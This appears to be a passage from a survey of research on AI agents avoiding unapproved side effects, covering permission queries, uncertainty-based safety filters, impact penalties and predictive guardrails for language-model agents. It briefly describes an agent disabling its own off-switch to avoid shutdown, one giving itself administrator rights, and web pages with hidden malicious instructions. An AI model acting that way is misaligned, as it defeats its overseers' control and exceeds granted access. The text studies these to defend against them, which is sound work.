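The algorithm always matched an exhaustive search, which was so slow that the team reported its running time only for $k$ up to 3. The greedy method was faster to compute and did about as well when $k$ was small, but it did worse as $k$ grew. Once $k$ approached the number of unknown carpets, even random questions did well, because a question that covers almost every carpet leaves little choice about which to include. Careful selection helped most when the robot could ask about 4 features and all 10 were relevant.

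Allowing revertible doors widened the gap. The greedy method used both parts of its question on door d2, asking whether it was locked and whether the robot would have to close it again. The minimax method asked about d2 and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step.

The team also tried giving each feature a probability of being free. When users nearly always refused, the choice of question made little difference because asking rarely helped. When they nearly always agreed, the greedy method caught up. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its prompts, so if those approvals are sincere, a coding agent would probably lose little by choosing its questions greedily.

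### Finding a first safe plan

The minimax method relies on the safe path around the edge of the grid. Without a known safe path, the agent has no plan to improve on and must first find out whether any safe plan exists. In the 2020 version, the agent has a probability that each feature is free, and it asks about one feature at a time until it either has a safe plan that reaches the goal or knows that none exists. It tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

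To prove that no safe plan exists, the agent must find a locked feature on every route. This is a set-cover problem, which means choosing items so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. Here each set contains the relevant features of one route, or more exactly, of one dominating policy.

Finding a safe plan is also a set-cover problem. The paper adapts the irreducible infeasible set from linear programming, calling on the idea of a smallest blockade. This is a group of features that leaves no safe plan if all of them are locked, but no longer does so if any one is free. The 2020 paper lists three routes for the robot, which change the carpet, b1 and d2, or b2 and d2. One blockade is the carpet and d2, and another is the carpet and both boxes. The robot has a safe plan once it knows of a free feature in every blockade. Permission to cross the carpet is enough, and so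 is permission to open d2 and move one of the boxes.

Each answer makes progress on one of the two problems, because a "yes" breaks every blockade that contains the feature and a "no" closes every route that contains it.

In the paper's small example, one route changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. The blockades are feature 1 alone, and features 2 and 3 together. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6. An obvious heuristic is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about the feature on it most likely to be free, which here is feature 2 or 3.

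The best order starts with feature 1. If it is locked, the agent can stop after one question, because both routes need it. If it is free, the agent asks about feature 2, and about feature 3 only if feature 2 is locked. The expected number of questions is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3) = 1.7.$$

Under the obvious heuristic the agent asks about feature 2 first. If it is free, a question about feature 1 settles the matter. If it is locked, the agent asks about feature 3, and then about feature 1 if feature 3 is free. The expected number is

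$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2) = 2.24.$$

The heuristic does worse because it accounts only for how a "yes" would help. A "no" about feature 1 ends the search at once, while a "no" about feature 2 leaves the other route open.

Finding the best order exactly is too slow for large problems. If the agent knew whether a safe plan existed, it could work on the matching set-cover problem and always ask the question that covers the most remaining sets on average. This comes close to the best order because questions have diminishing returns, a property the paper proves and calls adaptive submodularity. But the agent doesn't know which problem it is in, so the set-cover heuristic scores each feature on both:

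$$h(\phi) = p_F(\phi)\,\frac{\text{remaining blockades containing } \phi}{\text{remaining blockades}} + p_L(\phi)\,\frac{\text{remaining routes containing } \phi}{\text{remaining routes}},$$

where $p_F$ and $p_L$ are the probabilities that the feature is free or locked. In the example, feature 1 scores $0.5 \times \tfrac12 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$, and features 2 and 3 score 0.5 each, so the agent correctly starts with feature 1.

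This score doesn't account for the overall probability that a safe plan exists. Suppose feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.1. The set-cover heuristic still starts with feature 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. But a safe plan exists only 17% of the time, and the agent can usually rule one out fastest by learning that features 2 and 3 are both locked. A second heuristic, based on what the paper calls the inverse coverage ratio, estimates how many more questions each outcome would require, weighted by the outcome's probability. It starts with feature 2 and needs 2.09 questions on average.

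The tests used another 6 by 6 grid, with 5 random walls and 10 to 14 carpets, and ran 200 trials for each setting. Both heuristics needed nearly as few questions as the exact method and fewer than the simpler alternatives. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds to choose each question, while the heuristics were far quicker. The inverse-coverage heuristic came slightly closer to the optimum than the set-cover heuristic and took only slightly longer.

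Simpler rules were enough under some conditions: working on the blockades when most features were free, and working on the routes when most were locked. Picking the feature whose answer would most likely settle the matter did well when the probabilities varied widely, but much worse in some narrower ranges. On a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets, the agent spent 5 seconds listing as many routes and blockades as it could, then chose its question from the incomplete lists. The inverse-coverage heuristic again did best. Using incomplete lists can waste questions but can't make the agent unsafe, because it still checks its final plan against the full linear program.

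### What the method takes for granted

The guarantee of safety depends on several assumptions. The agent must have a correct world model and a complete list of features, which it and the user must understand in the same way. An answer about one feature must reveal nothing about another, and no feature can change unless the agent changes it. The user's answers must be true. The 2020 version also needs sensible probabilities, though wrong ones only lead to extra questions.

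These assumptions hold when an effect is unfamiliar only because nobody has asked about it, but the first fails when the agent has no category for the effect. Although the agent is cautious by default about unknown features on the list, the linear program doesn't constrain features missing from the list, so the agent treats those as free to change. If the list has no entry for scratches on the floor, the robot may scratch the floor while pushing box b1, and a user who agreed to the box being moved will not have been told about the scratches.

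The world model usually fails in the same place and can also be wrong about listed features. If it omits the chance that a box tips over, a plan that satisfies every constraint in the model can still break the box's contents. The 2020 paper notes that when outcomes are random, the agent could limit how often it expects to enter unsafe states instead of ruling them out, but that limit is only as reliable as the model's probabilities.

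When a reviewer's answers seem inconsistent, the agent's model can be missing a feature that explains them. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated delivery robot that at first knows only whether a door is open or closed. Its reviewer approves about half of its requests to open closed doors, apparently at random. The robot then searches its unused sensor data for something that predicts the answers, and finds that the reviewer approves light doors and rejects heavy ones. When its tasks varied, the robot learned the right amount of supervision for nearly every situation, even though 5% of the answers were random. When it repeated a single trip, it passed only one crosswalk and never discovered that visibility mattered there.

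The robot must also have met the same situation at least 30 times before it looks for a missing feature. That is reasonable for doors but doesn't help with a deletion that happens once. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot asks a person to teach it a new feature when the features it knows explain the person's input poorly. Both methods depend on someone already supervising the robot, so they help little when it has no reason to involve anyone.

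Even if the list is complete, the user and the agent may interpret its entries differently. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that finding query representations people can interpret is still largely an open problem. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) relaxes the assumption that the user and the agent share a model of the task. Its planner looks for subgoals the user has left unstated, even when it doesn't know exactly how the user pictures the task, and generates an optimal number of queries to confirm them. The evidence so far comes from standard planning benchmarks, not human users.

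Users also don't usually list what the agent may change and what it may not. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter, or the person may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it would vary if the person were controlling it, and a language model helps discount features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then tells the person it is unsure about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, such requests led to significantly more accurate estimates of what the person wanted than random queries. The robot still has to choose from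 a list of candidate features that someone has given it.

Independence is the easiest assumption to relax, and relaxing it reduces the number of questions. The 2018 paper suggests asking about only one box if all boxes are known to have the same status. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) goes further by training a classifier to extend answers to similar states. The agent uses its limited budget to ask about the groups of states where recent feedback has most contradicted its predictions. It also chooses the form of each query, for example a request for approval of an action or for a correction. In simulations, the agent learned less per query from approvals than from corrections, though corrections require constant supervision. But this agent starts by assuming that none of its actions has a bad side effect, the opposite of the rule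 that unknown features are locked, so it suits a training phase better than initial deployment.

Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that an agent that refuses any side effect the user hasn't allowed will stop if every route has one. This makes the method unsuitable when the user would rather the agent finish the task with as little damage as possible.

The assumption most at risk with a tired reviewer is that answers are truthful. Treating a bad effect as an unlimited loss makes sense only if the reviewer never misses one. Otherwise every approval carries an unacceptable risk, and the agent should never ask. If a reviewer independently catches each bad effect 90% of the time, asking about four features that should all be locked leads to at least one wrong approval 34% of the time. The planner then looks for the best route through everything marked free, so it is likely to use a wrongly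 approved feature if that offers a shortcut. None of the later methods solves this problem. Basich and colleagues tolerate a few random answers, and Anand and Saisubramanian assume feedback is always accurate.

One way to limit the damage is to make each approval cover less. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies the "unknown means locked" rule to language-model agents in customer service, and checks each change to the records before it takes effect. If the agent lacks the reason for a cancellation, it asks the customer, but the reply doesn't count as permission to cancel. A separate component shows the customer the exact action and its consequences, and the customer can then approve that action for one use. If the action or its consequences change, the agent has to ask again. In the robot's world, by contrast, a feature stays free once the user has approved it, so a single careless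 "yes" can affect every later plan.

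## How can an agent detect an outcome that fits no known category?

An agent that asks only about the features on its list will never ask about a scratch on the floor if scratches aren't listed. To detect such an effect before causing it, the agent needs a signal that doesn't depend on having a category for the effect. It could use disagreement among its own predictions, the lack of any evidence about how much the user values an outcome, or the number of options an outcome would close off.

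### Scoring how unfamiliar something is

A novelty score rises as an input becomes less like a model's training data. Density scores come from a model that estimates how probable an input is, and a low probability counts as novel. Reconstruction scores come from a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The network learns to rebuild only the kinds of image it has seen, so a poor copy suggests something new. Ensemble disagreement is measured across several models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Training makes their predictions similar where examples are plentiful but doesn't make them agree elsewhere, so disagreement suggests an unfamiliar input.

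These scores detect odd situations when a robot applies them to its current camera images, but an odd situation may have a harmless outcome. The seagulls that stopped the driverless cars in Boston are an example. To detect an odd outcome in advance, the robot has to score its world model's prediction instead. Reconstruction error requires an original image to compare with the copy, and no image of the future exists yet. The robot can still compute a density score, but it measures only whether the predicted state is familiar.

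Checking only the predicted outcome can miss an unfamiliar one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car's world model learns from images and steering commands, and it represents each image as a latent state, a short list of numbers. The training drives never entered one rectangular danger zone. When the researchers had the model predict a drive into that zone, the predicted car jumped out of it and reappeared somewhere safe, because the model had learned to produce states like those in its training data. A check on the predicted state would find nothing unusual.

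### Scoring the step instead of the result

The combination of a state and an action can be unfamiliar even when the predicted result looks normal. Seo and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of small networks, five for the robot tasks and ten for the car, to predict the next latent state from that combination. Their score is the divergence among the predictions:

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k).$$

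Here $f_k$ is the probability distribution that predictor $k$ gives for the next state, $K$ is the number of predictors, and $H$ is entropy. The paper uses Rényi entropy, which is quick to compute for bell-shaped distributions. The first term is the total uncertainty of the pooled predictions. The second is the average uncertainty within each prediction, which represents inherent randomness. Subtracting the second from the first leaves epistemic uncertainty.

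Suppose two predictors forecast how far a block will slide. If both forecast 10 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the score is 0 because the forecasts are identical, even though each is uncertain. If one forecasts 8 cm and the other 12 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the score is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. If those standard deviations are 4 cm instead, the score drops to 0.12 because the forecast ranges largely overlap.

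Seo and colleagues compared several scores on a version of the car task in which the car must stay within a central strip. None of the 1,000 training drives leaves the strip. The researchers knew the car's exact dynamics, so they could work out which states still allowed it to avoid a crash.

| Score | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Drives kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent state alone | 44% | 1% | 64% |
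| Density of state and action | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| Variance among the ensemble's forecasts | 3% | 11% | 94% |
| Ensemble divergence | 5% | 7% | 97% |

Adding the action to the same kind of density model cut the share of unsafe states it missed from 44% to 12%. The plain variance doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness, but it did nearly as well as the divergence here because little about this car's motion is random.

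### Known failures and unfamiliar ones

A score only helps if the robot acts on it early enough. The team's system, UNISafe, combines two sets of states. Known failures are states that a classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled examples, marks with a negative value. Out-of-distribution failures are those the robot reaches by a step whose divergence $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, which conformal prediction sets from held-out familiar runs. The safety margin of a state is the smaller of the two margins,

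$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. It is negative when the state is in either set.

UNISafe then learns the worst margin the robot will encounter from each state if it acts as safely as possible. A negative value means failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Before each action, the system checks this value for the predicted next state and, if it is too low, replaces the action with the safest one it has learned.

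Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated Franka robot arm, which had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 random starts, the arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a filter for known failures only, and 20% with UNISafe. The success rate rose from 58% without a filter to 72% with UNISafe. Using plain variance instead of the divergence lowered the failure rate to 18%, but 28% of runs timed out, compared with 8% for UNISafe. The variance-based filter probably treated ordinary randomness in how the blocks touch as danger and kept interfering.

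On a real Franka arm playing Jenga, the team replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had knocked the tower over. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the filter for known failures, but in only 8% with UNISafe. Since every sequence had knocked the tower over, this test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interfere with a good move.

The benefit depended on how well the training data covered the failures. When the data for another car task contained no failures, the filter for known failures did no better than chance, with 50% accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe states. UNISafe reached 84%. After the team added 500 random drives to the data, some of which ended in failure, both filters reached 97%.

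### If the robot asked instead

UNISafe normally replaces a risky action without consulting anyone. Seo and colleagues recommend that the robot halt and request human help only when the divergence is too high even for its safest action.

Asking a person earlier would help with harmless surprises, because UNISafe counts every sufficiently unfamiliar outcome as a failure, while a person could recognise the harmless ones. But the filter replaced about 38% of actions in the block task, so the robot would have to ask once about a whole manoeuvre instead of about each movement. It would also need a position where it could wait for an answer without the tower falling.

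The question to the reviewer is harder to get right, because the robot has a number that represents disagreement but no description of the effect. It could turn the predicted state back into an image and show that to the reviewer, but the image might look falsely familiar, and a reviewer who sees an intact tower will probably approve. It would be safer to show the real scene and the proposed movement, with a warning that the prediction is unreliable. How often the reviewer catches a problem then depends on how well they can predict what the movement will do.

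### When the predictors agree and are wrong

Low disagreement doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction, especially many steps ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model that UNISafe uses. They had the models predict 50 steps ahead on four simulated control tasks, such as making a cheetah run, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error kept growing. The models also overestimated the rewards.

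Berger and colleagues measured the gap between disagreement and error directly. The gap probably arises because the predictions drift back towards well-trained regions of latent space, where the ensemble agrees. They saw this drift in two-dimensional plots and present it as an observation, not a definitive finding.

An agent therefore shouldn't judge a long plan by the disagreement at its end. UNISafe is partly protected because it uses the worst margin anywhere in the plan, so an early spike in disagreement still counts. But errors also built up from familiar starting states while disagreement stayed low throughout, so there would be no spike to detect.

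Predictors can also all make the same error from the first step. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car drives onto a slippery patch that makes it go 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's divergence score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, and was no higher inside the patch than outside it. All the predictors had learned the normal speed from the same drives, so they made similar predictions.

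Cao and Bansal's alternative compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. The error is $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$, the distance between the observed latent state and the predicted one. The filter uses recent errors to set the width of a region around its next prediction, and judges the next action by the worst state in that region. They compared four filters in 480 runs on a real Franka arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they fed the world model delayed camera images, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other three. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it treated many states as unfamiliar.

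This method detects errors only after they occur. It can detect a slippery floor from the start of a skid, but if the first error is a deleted file, the harm is already done. A software agent could still use the method on harmless steps. For example, if listing a folder returns files the agent didn't predict, the agent has a reason to ask before deleting any of them.

### Outcomes whose value nobody considered

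An agent may predict an outcome perfectly and still have no evidence about whether its user would mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through it.

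Inverse reward design, on which Mindermann and colleagues built their questions about flights, treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants in the environment she had in mind. The probability that her true preferences are the weights $w$ is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $\tilde w$ are the weights she wrote, $\tilde M$ is the training environment, and $\tilde\phi$ records how much of each feature the robot meets when it follows her weights there. The constant $\beta$ represents how good she is at writing reward functions, $P(w)$ is the robot's belief beforehand, and $\tilde Z(w)$ adjusts for the other reward functions she could have written.

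If the training environment has no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward function Alice writes, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the fraction. The robot can therefore learn something about dirt and grass from her reward function, but nothing about lava. The wide spread of plausible weights for lava lets the robot identify it as something she never considered, without anyone listing it as dangerous.

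The robot samples plausible weights and chooses the route with the best worst case. Suppose a cell of lava might be worth 1, 0 or −10, and a shortcut over two such cells avoids 0.3 in travel penalties. The worst case is −20 for the shortcut and −0.3 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a robot that had 50 sensor readings for each cell but no label for lava. When Alice's reward function used the raw readings, the robot avoided lava about as well as it had with a label. It did much worse when her function used a classifier that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier had to put lava into one of these classes and sometimes labeled it "target". A coding agent that classifies .env.old as an old file has the same problem.

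Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method assumes the reward function is correct for the training environment. If the training room contains vases and Alice's reward function sends the robot through them, the robot will take that as evidence that she doesn't mind broken vases.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would steer around a giant pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem. Asking about lava would be worthwhile only if the detour around it were long.

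### Measuring the size of an effect without naming it

Novelty is a poor measure of importance. Lava and a pot of gold can be equally novel, and deleting a file is familiar but can do great damage. Two measures from the research on side effects instead estimate how much an action changes what the agent could do afterwards, so they don't need a list of harmful effects.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

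$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big),$$

where $s$ is the state after the action, $s'$ the baseline state if the agent had done nothing, and $S$ the set of all states. As before, $R(s;x)$ is the highest probability of ever getting from $s$ to $x$.

Attainable utility, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures the change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

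$$d_{AU}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect under goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing.

Suppose a folder holds three files, and deletion is permanent. Each file is either present or gone, so there are eight possible states, all reachable at first. Deleting one file leaves four reachable, a loss of 0.5, and deleting all three leaves one, a loss of 0.88. A cruder measure, based on whether the agent can return to the starting state, gives the maximum score in both cases.

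To calculate attainable utility, suppose there are three other goals. Publishing a report needs A and is worth 10. Repeating an analysis needs both A and B and is worth 6. Freeing disk space is worth 4, plus 1 for each file already deleted.

| Files deleted | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| all three | 0.88 | 0.95 |

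Relative reachability gives each single deletion the same score because it weights all states equally. Attainable utility gives them different scores, but only because the goals include uses for A and B.

The choice of goals mattered less than one might expect. Turner and colleagues generated goals at random and penalised the agent for changing its ability to achieve them. They tested this in five small grid worlds, with hazards such as a crate the agent could push irretrievably into a corner. Their full method achieved the best outcome in all five, and a simpler version needed only five random goals to work in the crate world. Their explanation is that very different goals depend on many of the same things, so an action that damages one tends to damage others.

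Attainable utility also counts gains in the agent's ability, which the standard form of relative reachability does not. In one of the worlds, the agent can disable its off-switch, which leaves it more able to pursue almost any goal. A software agent that gives itself administrator rights also gains ability without making any state unreachable, and its user would want to know.

Comparing an action with inaction over a single step can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately appears to change very little. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996 and a single goal of staying switched on, the penalty is 1 instead of 250. They corrected this by predicting several steps of inaction after each choice.

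### Should a large effect trigger a question?

The grid-world agents used these scores as penalties, but an agent could instead ask for approval whenever a score is high. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary question instead of blocking the task. However, the scores don't reflect what the user wants, so a request to empty a folder would trigger a question whose answer is obvious. But a rude email to a client would score close to zero if all the agent's other goals concern files.

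Both measures work without a list of harmful effects, but they detect an effect only if the agent's description of the world includes it. If an agent records only that a hard drive is present, erasing the drive with a magnet doesn't change the reachability it measures. Relative reachability also requires comparing all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond grid worlds. Doing nothing is sometimes a bad baseline. In their example, a car on a winding road would crash if the agent driving it did nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

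Language models can replace the calculation of attainable utility. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several models score each possible action and a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring. The agent picks the action with the highest

$$U(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \lvert q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\rvert,$$

where $U$ is how useful the agent rates the action, $q_i$ is the score from model $i$, and $a_0$ is the baseline. The weight $\lambda$ rises after a violation and falls after acceptable behaviour, which steers the long-run violation rate towards a chosen target. If the baseline is to ask a person, the formula becomes a rule for escalation.

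In a text adventure game with annotated ethical violations, five small models constrained a stronger one. With a target of 15%, the rate of avoidable violations, as judged by another model, fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the game reward stayed about the same. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the average reward dropped from 54.0 to 39.5.

Each of the five models judged a named concern, such as harm or honesty, so the method still depends on known categories. An effect unrelated to these concerns may leave every score unchanged. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. Their guarantee assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, and asking a person for approval meets that condition only if that person never approves a harmful effect.

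## Can language-model agents predict their side effects before they act?

Given the history of a task and a proposed action, a language model can predict what the screen, terminal or file system would show next, in words that a reviewer can read. Robots' world models produce numbers or images instead, and the images can look falsely familiar. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven computer settings, including web pages, Android phones and command lines. In one example, the model reads a Python script, works out how large its arrays are, and predicts that the script will run out of memory.

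A predictive guardrail adds a safety judgement to the forecast, then either passes the forecast to the agent as advice or blocks the action. Its main purpose is to catch delayed harm. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has set up lighting software for a video game and later plans to update the graphics driver to train a model. The update would help with the training but break the lighting software. A check of the command alone would miss this problem because the command is an ordinary driver update.

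### SafePred: comparing a forecast with written rules

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before the task starts, a language model turns safety documents into a list of rules and merges duplicates. The system adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal.

When the agent proposes an action, the world model receives it along with the task, the rules, the agent's plan, a description of the screen and up to seven recent steps. It predicts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether the action is irreversible. It then lists any rules the action would break, and a fixed formula converts those violations into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its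 plan and proposes something else.

In one case, the agent needed an administrator password, and the world model predicted that the agent would type the placeholder "password". After the warning, the agent stopped and waited for someone to enter the real password.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the agent followed the rules in 99% of tasks, up from 87%, and completed 35%, up from 22%. Each task also used almost twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took three times as long. On WASP, where web pages contain hidden malicious instructions, compliance with the rules rose from 54.8% to 97.6%.

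Much of this gain came from resisting attacks. The evidence on delayed side effects is thinner. Chen and colleagues picked out 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, and the unprotected agent already followed the rules in 93.2% of them, failing in only three. SafePred prevented all three failures. A generic safety prompt did too, but the agent then completed only 2.3% of the tasks.

### DreamGuard: a faster forecast without words

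Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) dropped the written forecast in *DreamGuard* to save time. Their guardrail is meant for harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared workspace and later create a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but the last one exposes confidential data.

A language model converts the instruction, observations and actions into numbers. A small network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run so far and predicts how the proposed action would change it. DreamGuard uses this prediction to estimate $p^{\text{haz}}$, the chance that the action causes harm directly, and $p^{\text{pre}}$, a measure of whether the run is heading towards harm. In training, the target for $p^{\text{pre}}$ is 1 at a harmful step and shrinks exponentially going back through the steps before it.

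Early signs of harm are often weak, so DreamGuard tracks $p^{\text{pre}}$ with both a running average and an average over recent steps. It combines these with $p^{\text{haz}}$ using a "noisy-or" formula,

$$S = 1 - \prod_i (1 - w_i p_i),$$

where the $p_i$ are the three signals and the $w_i$ are their weights. With weights of 1, three signals of 0.3 give a combined score of 0.66. DreamGuard blocks the action if $p^{\text{haz}}$ exceeds one threshold, holds it if $S$ exceeds another, and otherwise lets it pass.

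Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then applied it unchanged to three others. They also retested SafePred.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
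| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took at least 7 seconds. DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, but in only 34.8% on ASSE-Security. Its false alarms rose on every new benchmark, so an agent that asked a person about each action DreamGuard held would need to be recalibrated for a new setting. The reviewer would see only a score, as with UNISafe.

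SafePred did far worse here than in its developers' own tests. A system that depends on written rules may do badly when the rules don't suit the benchmark.

### Do forecasts make agents safer?

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) compared three settings. With no prediction, the agent acted on its own reasoning. With optional prediction, it could ask a world model about an action and was free to ignore the answer. With a gate, the world model checked actions before they took effect and could send them back for revision. The world model made its forecasts using SafePred's method, and by default the same model served as both agent and predictor.

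The team ran four agents in two environments. HarnessAudit has digital workflows with limits on which tools, files and information the agent may use. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. Each cell below gives results for no prediction, optional prediction and the gate, in that order. The HarnessAudit figures are scores out of 100, and the last column is the percentage of IS-Bench tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

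| Agent | HarnessAudit: safety | HarnessAudit: completion | IS-Bench: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

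In the digital workflows, the gate improved safety for all four agents, by 3 to 10 points, though three of them completed less. In the household tasks, it helped only Gemini. The gate used about 850,000 tokens per task in the digital workflows, 6.3 times the 135,000 used without prediction. In the household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many tokens as without prediction.

Giving agents the option to consult a world model's forecasts made two of them less safe in the digital workflows. Agents consulted the world model in 25–47% of those runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model.

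A model may learn little from forecasting the results of its own actions. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this with three models in a text-based household game. Showing the models the true result of each option raised their accuracy by 8 to 11 points, but their own forecasts changed it by only −1.2 to +0.1 points. The smallest model, Llama-8B, predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail. Its accuracy rose by 5 points when it was given forecasts from a stronger model.

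This suggests using a separate predictor, but that alone doesn't solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues paired the Qwen agent with predictors from other model families, optional forecasts still made it less safe, and the gate still improved safety but reduced how much work the agent completed.

### Why an accurate predictor can miss most risks

Most steps in a typical run are harmless, so a predictor can be right about most steps while missing the few risky ones. If 50 of 1,000 steps are risky, recall is the share of those 50 that the predictor flags.

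| Predictor | Risky steps flagged | Harmless steps flagged | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Rarely warns | 15 | 5 | 96% | 30% |
| Often warns | 45 | 95 | 90% | 90% |

The predictor that rarely warns is the most accurate, but it misses 35 risky steps. An agent that asks about every warning would do much better with the least accurate of the three. That predictor leads to 120 more questions, which take 120 minutes at 1 minute each, as in the earlier example. The reviewer sees 30 more risky steps and, at a 90% catch rate, stops 27 of them. If each would have taken 1,000 minutes to repair, that saves 27,000 minutes of repair work.

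Zhao and colleagues found this gap between accuracy and recall in seven predictors they tested on recorded runs. They also varied the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead each predictor had to predict. In the digital workflows, the first horizon covered the proposed action and the sixth covered the fifth action after it. For example, an agent might inspect an internal report, draft a summary, and then publish a version containing personal data. When the agent proposes the inspection, the violation is at the third horizon.

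Several models' recall dropped sharply after the first horizon, even where accuracy stayed fairly stable. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall held up comparatively well when it judged the later step directly instead of simulating every step in between. Still, warnings about the next action are generally more reliable than warnings about actions several steps away, so an agent shouldn't assume the whole plan is safe because an early check found no problem.

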